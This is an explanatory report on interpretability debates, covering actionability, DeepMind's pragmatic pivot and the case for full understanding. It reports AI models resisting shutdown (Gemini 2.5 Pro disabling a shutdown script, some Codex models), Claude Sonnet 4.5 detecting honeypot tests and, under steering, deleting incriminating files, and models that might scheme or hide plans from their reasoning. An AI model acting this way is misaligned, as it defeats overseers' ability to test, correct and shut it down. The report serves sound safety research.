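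Orgad and colleagues define actionability as the extent to which insights enable "concrete decisions and interventions beyond interpretability research itself". A discovery that helps only other interpretability researchers isn't actionable by this definition, however much it explains. The word already had a narrower meaning in research on automated decisions, where an actionable explanation tells people what they could change to get a different result, such as the income they would need for a loan. The new definition also covers actions by developers, doctors, regulators and anyone else who can use a finding.

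Actionability is a matter of degree, and the paper measures it along two dimensions:

- Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action. At the low end, a paper might remark that its findings could inform safety research. At the high end, it gives an exact procedure, with code.
- Validation is how well they have tested the action. At the low end, they only suggest that it might help. At the high end, they carry it out and measure the result.

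The companion guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), includes a robotics example that does well on both dimensions. Researchers traced a robot's performance back to individual training demonstrations and removed the harmful ones. The robot then achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. According to the guide, most interpretability work is low on both dimensions.

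The method from Huang and colleagues is harder to classify. Orgad and colleagues cite it as a way to decide whether to return a model's answer or pass the question to another system. Huang and colleagues measured how well they could predict errors, but didn't test whether acting on the predictions would improve a system's answers. To show the value of such decisions, Orgad and colleagues cite a system that matched GPT-4 while cutting costs by up to 98%. They acknowledge in an appendix that this system used a separate scoring function instead of interpretability. The example therefore shows that these decisions are valuable, but not that making them requires looking inside a model.

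### Why so little of the research is actionable

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives first. Journals and conferences don't require practical results, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, researchers get quick feedback from benchmarks, but interpretability has few clear signals of success.

The methods are another obstacle. Researchers often study small models on simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word, and the results may not hold for a model that writes long answers. They also rarely compare their methods with prompting or fine-tuning.

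Even a method that works can be hard to adopt. Engineers need specialist knowledge and software to use it, and most techniques require access to a model's weights and activations. The companies that own the most powerful models usually keep both private, so outsiders can't apply those techniques to the models where they would matter most.

At least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of the workshop's submissions. The share could well be higher for interpretability research in general, because these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop with "actionable" in its name. On the other hand, one critical reviewer was enough for a submission to count, even if the others disagreed, and authors had no chance to reply. Reviewers were also likely to look for the quality that the workshop had asked for. The figure shows that many researchers struggled to persuade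 sympathetic readers that their work was useful. It doesn't measure how much of the work was useless, or establish that the remaining 78.2% had practical value.

### Tests against ordinary methods

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary baselines, and call comparing them only with each other "grading on a curve". For example, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to change when a model refuses requests should check whether a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning works better. In *AxBench*, which made this kind of comparison, sparse autoencoders did worse than the baselines.

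They propose several further tests for methods that change a model's behaviour:

- The components that an explanation identifies should really cause the behaviour, so that changing them has the predicted effect.
- The finding should hold for other models, sizes and wordings.
- The change should leave unrelated abilities intact, which researchers can check with standard benchmarks.

Explanations for people need different tests, because an accurate explanation can still be useless to a doctor who doesn't understand it. The most direct test is whether people work faster or make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. For regulators, the test is whether a method makes safety audits and similar checks more practical.

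The papers by Huang and McKenzie both included ordinary baselines, and their results show that the best method can depend on what a user needs. Counterfactual simulation takes more computation than reading off the model's confidence and had little advantage on familiar prompts, but it usually predicted errors better on unfamiliar ones. McKenzie's probes were less accurate than the best language models but used far less computation. A company that monitors millions of conversations might reasonably choose the probes, while one that checks a few important decisions might prefer a language model.

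A method can also be useful without improving understanding, as Marks had pointed out about probes, so rewarding only useful results could discourage researchers from seeking explanations. Orgad and colleagues want the field to reward practical contributions alongside explanatory depth, which would reduce this risk.

They concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability outperforms the alternatives with little extra effort. They think it is too early to give up, because the models have existed in their current form for only about five years.

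### The reply on basic science

Some researchers, including David Bau, defend interpretability as basic science. Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree, and they call conceptual and theoretical work valuable and necessary. They don't want every project to produce something practical straight away, but they argue that the field will have more impact if researchers keep track of what their findings make possible. They add that a successful application is evidence that a finding is real and not an artefact of the method.

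This reply works better as advice to researchers than as a rule for reviewers. The paper proposes actionability as a core evaluation criterion, and its checklist begins with a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve. The guide advises researchers to start with a problem rather than a method. A project that begins with curiosity about a strange behaviour would do badly on the first checklist item, even though nobody has forbidden such projects. How much this matters will depend on how much weight reviewers give the criterion.

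Researchers also disagree about which uses should count. Some think safety is the only worthwhile goal, and worry that insights that improve safety could also help companies build more capable models. Orgad and colleagues count improvements in performance as well as safety, because their framework starts from the needs of the people who use a model. By their standard, a finding that makes a model cheaper to train is actionable even if it doesn't improve safety.

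### The second workshop

The same seven organisers scheduled a second workshop for 9 October 2026 in San Francisco, moving it from ICML, which covers all of machine learning, to COLM, a conference on language models. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) asked for contributions that "move beyond theoretical analysis" and demonstrate concrete improvements, but remained open to work on the difficulties of putting findings into practice. It still welcomed a range of applications, though COLM is a less natural place than ICML for research on health records, image classifiers or recommender systems, all of which had posters in 2025.

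## The NeurIPS 2025 workshop and the dispute over pragmatic research

The second Mechanistic Interpretability workshop took place in San Diego on 7 December 2025, during NeurIPS. More than 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next workshop. NeurIPS lists twelve organisers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Fazl Barez, who had been a panellist at the Actionable Interpretability workshop in July.

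The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited papers that "convincingly argue for why they further the field", by which it meant improving people's ability to understand neural networks from their internal states. In an August notice, it promised "an expansive view" of what could count. Authors didn't have to show a practical use, whereas the July workshop had asked for applications and comparisons with other techniques.

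One attendee, who wrote about the conference in *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), presented three papers at the workshop. The first traced adversarial attacks, which alter an input to fool a model, to interference between features that share the same neurons. The second examined how correlations in the training data arrange such features into circles and clusters. The third introduced ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature.

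The workshop had three keynote speakers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the story of the company's interpretability research, and Been Kim summarised 15 years of the field in 15 minutes. Sarah Schwettmann, co-founder of the research lab Transluce, gave a talk called *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). Kim and Schwettmann had also spoken at the July workshop. David Bau also gave a short talk responding to a blog post that Nanda's team had published days earlier.

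### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In that post, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, choosing problems by their importance for safety and checking progress on tasks that researchers can carry out now. The team's overall aim is for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities) to go well.

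A project starts from a goal that would help with this, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Those models don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, the task might be to find a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppress the difference. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the real goal.

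They then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and develop new methods only if these fail. The team followed this advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they didn't investigate further. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

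The team also allows projects that begin with curiosity, but recommends a time limit. Its own target is two weeks, after which researchers should look for a proxy task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or set one limited extension.

A MATS project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin illustrates this approach. To find out what a model learns when it is trained to reason, they compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two differed most at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait", which suggested that it already had the skill and mainly needed a signal for when to use it. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination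 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Venhoff and Arcuschin found this proxy task after they had the insight, an order the team considers perfectly acceptable.

The team had two main reasons for the change. Newer models do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests or gaming their training, so there is more to study directly. Progress on reverse-engineering had also been disappointing. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post came out, Nanda (2025) recalled that he spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but learned little about whether they were useful until the team tried them on tasks.

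### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Some of these tests are "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes 100 honeypots in which the model never misbehaved. In over 80% of them, however, it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

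To find out, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for directions in the activations that represent this awareness. They made four steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they took the activations at the final token of the first prompt and subtracted those at the final token of the second. They then steered the model away from the first prompt's direction at every token as it worked through the honeypots.

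They did the same with ten features from a sparse autoencoder, including "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. They also tried the method on two other sets of scenarios:

| Test | Model mentions a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Misbehaviour of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 |
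|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The DeepMind team describes the result as misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%". That is close to the highest rate for any steering vector, and most gave 5% or less. It amounts to only about eight responses to 100 prompts. The effect is probably real, because steering with ten random features produced no misbehaviour. But 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside tests.

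The DeepMind team also writes that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. Anthropic concludes more cautiously that the model's good behaviour depended partly on this awareness. Even with the most effective steering vectors, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessor, and steering made no difference on financial crimes. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model really was fairly well aligned.

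Steering may also have caused some of the misbehaviour. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. This is unusual for the model, so steering may have damaged its reasoning. A vector for the idea of a test could also represent something about ethics. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but couldn't rule it out.

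Nanda said in his talk that the field's ambitious methods had been useless in this example, while a single pair of prompts had worked. But the system card reports a use for sparse autoencoders, which revealed the concepts that became more active on these tests during training. In a separate experiment with longer, multi-turn scenarios, steering against the "Fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, as did steering with the vector from the fictional and real prompts. Anthropic didn't scale the two types of vector to the same strength, so the experiment can't settle which is better. It does show that researchers could get a useful answer without the more complicated method.

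The example does well by the actionability standards that Orgad and colleagues later proposed, because the finding changed how Anthropic interpreted a safety test. The obvious alternative was to write more convincing scenarios, but the DeepMind team argues that this is very hard with a model so good at spotting artificial ones.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a MATS project in which other researchers worked on the same problem by training models to act differently under evaluation. Because the researchers know how such a model behaves outside tests, they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or something else.

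Anthropic recommended making the examination of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release. It investigated evaluation awareness again in its *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*. In 2026 it included analyses of internals in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of that model's system card.

### Bau's defence of curiosity

At the workshop, David Bau answered the DeepMind post with a story about Venetian glass. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how, by 1600, the glassmakers of Murano had turned an art into a practical trade by grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships they could not yet see by eye. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter, which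 supported Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment. For most of history, the human mind was the only example of rational thought, and now people have another they can take apart and inspect. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. He isn't against practical work, and his own lab studies how to detect deception by models. He considers helping people learn from AI the lab's most important goal.

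A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had long been thinking about the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added some of this context to the post. He replied that some questions are more important than others and that he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings".

This brings Bau closer to the DeepMind team, which also wants curious researchers to begin somewhere promising. Galileo's observations might have passed the team's test, since they bore on a well-known dispute and other people with good telescopes could check them. His story is also a single success and leaves out the curious people who found nothing, so it can't be used to judge how much of a field's effort should go into open exploration.

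The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument is about what one more researcher should work on. Many people enter the field because they enjoy basic science, so the team expects too much basic science relative to its value. This is an impression, and the team says it is hard to tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

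The two-week limit is harder to defend, because some of the work the team most admires did not follow its process. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Another of Lindsey's projects, which led to the Assistant Axis, ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found anything. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before then. The team thinks this approach works for him because his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where plenty is left to discover. If so, the time limit is sensible for newcomers working on well-studied public models, but it is a poor guide to how the best discoveries happen.

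Bau and the DeepMind team also have different goals for the research. The team writes that starting from a safety goal matters less for people who only want to understand networks, though it thinks they should still test their findings on objective tasks. Someone who shares Bau's interest in the nature of thought could accept the advice about testing without accepting the rest.

### The case for full understanding

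In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to fully understand how neural networks work, which the DeepMind team had given up. He shares the team's interest in safety but thinks full understanding would serve it better.

Gao compares partial methods to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects the difference to matter most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

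The shutdown case doesn't answer this point. In that case, the model's written reasoning contained the explanation, and changing the prompt confirmed it. A scheming model could leave its plan out of its written reasoning and respond to the new prompt in whatever way looked innocent.

Gao also expects future models to be very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. He compares working without that understanding to changing a program's settings at random until it works again.

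The DeepMind team's main complaint about this kind of research is that people can't tell whether they are making progress. Gao disagrees, and describes two measures:

- For features, researchers write an explanation of when each one activates, use the explanation to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before.
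- For circuits (the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour), researchers disrupt everything that their explanation treats as irrelevant. If they have found the whole circuit, the behaviour should survive.

Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees the zero scores as room for improvement. He admits that researchers have an incentive to avoid stricter tests, because their results will look less impressive, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

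As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with a well-known one from 2022. The 2022 circuit, for a simple language task, had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLP layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, his team trains new models designed to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, and that the method can't scale to the most advanced models. He hopes that fully understanding GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would help researchers learn how to understand larger ones.

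Both sides agree that research needs feedback but disagree about what should provide it. Gao's measures check an explanation against the network itself. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on one such measure, reconstruction error, and found it hard to interpret. An error of zero would be excellent, but nobody knew what a smaller error allowed people to do. The team therefore wants to judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, like any other approach. Gao's tests are stricter than reconstruction error because they also require a correct explanation in terms people can understand, but a higher score still doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

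One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because AI models contain much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter argued that even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter also saw little reason to call the research ambitious instead of pragmatic if it aims only for more reliable answers, but liked most of the work Gao describes and thought much of it more likely to remain useful for very different AI systems.

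Another commenter pointed out a limit on pragmatic methods. If developers use a signal from a model's internals to correct its behaviour, they may make the signal harder to detect without fixing the problem. A deeper explanation might help them find and fix the cause. Developers therefore have a reason to seek one even when a probe already detects the behaviour, provided they can find it in time.

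### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

Rewarding scores on proxy tasks could discourage researchers from seeking explanations, just as rewarding practical results could. The DeepMind team acknowledges a version of this danger, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and miss every model that deceives more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep checking how their proxy task differs from the real goal, and to replace the task when it stops being a good guide.

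It also argues that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask others to discover it, as Marks and colleagues did, or they can test a prediction based on their explanation of a model's behaviour. For instance, someone who thinks they know why a model deceives a user should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception.

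This makes the approach much less narrow than its critics might fear, since good scientists already test their explanations this way. The team adds the condition that the prediction should not be only about interpretability concepts. For example, it is better to show that steering with prompts about tests changes how often the model attempts blackmail, because people already care about blackmail. Showing only that a feature affects the model and has a label about tests isn't enough.

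A successful prediction can still be weak evidence, so someone has to judge how the researchers arrived at it. In another MATS project, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso found features that seemed to represent whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline questions it could have answered. Many arbitrary vectors might also disrupt a model's willingness to answer, but the team found this result convincing because they had not looked for features related to declining questions. A score alone would not have shown how they found the features.

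### The dispute in 2026

ICML (2026) listed a third Mechanistic Interpretability workshop for that year's conference in Seoul. Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Both had worked with Nanda before. Lee had helped organise the San Diego workshop, and Arcuschin Moreno had worked on the reasoning-models project, which the DeepMind team supervised.

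The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), took no side in the dispute. It welcomed everything from new tools and applications to theory, including unfinished work and papers that ICML had already accepted.

Supporters of ambitious research also held their own meetings. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* describes one in April 2026, the second in a series on physics and AI safety. In the keynote, Lucas Teixeira presented a programme that uses ideas from physics to seek statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it might fail. Its supporters think the usual methods for probing, steering and explaining models are not faithful enough to provide such guarantees.
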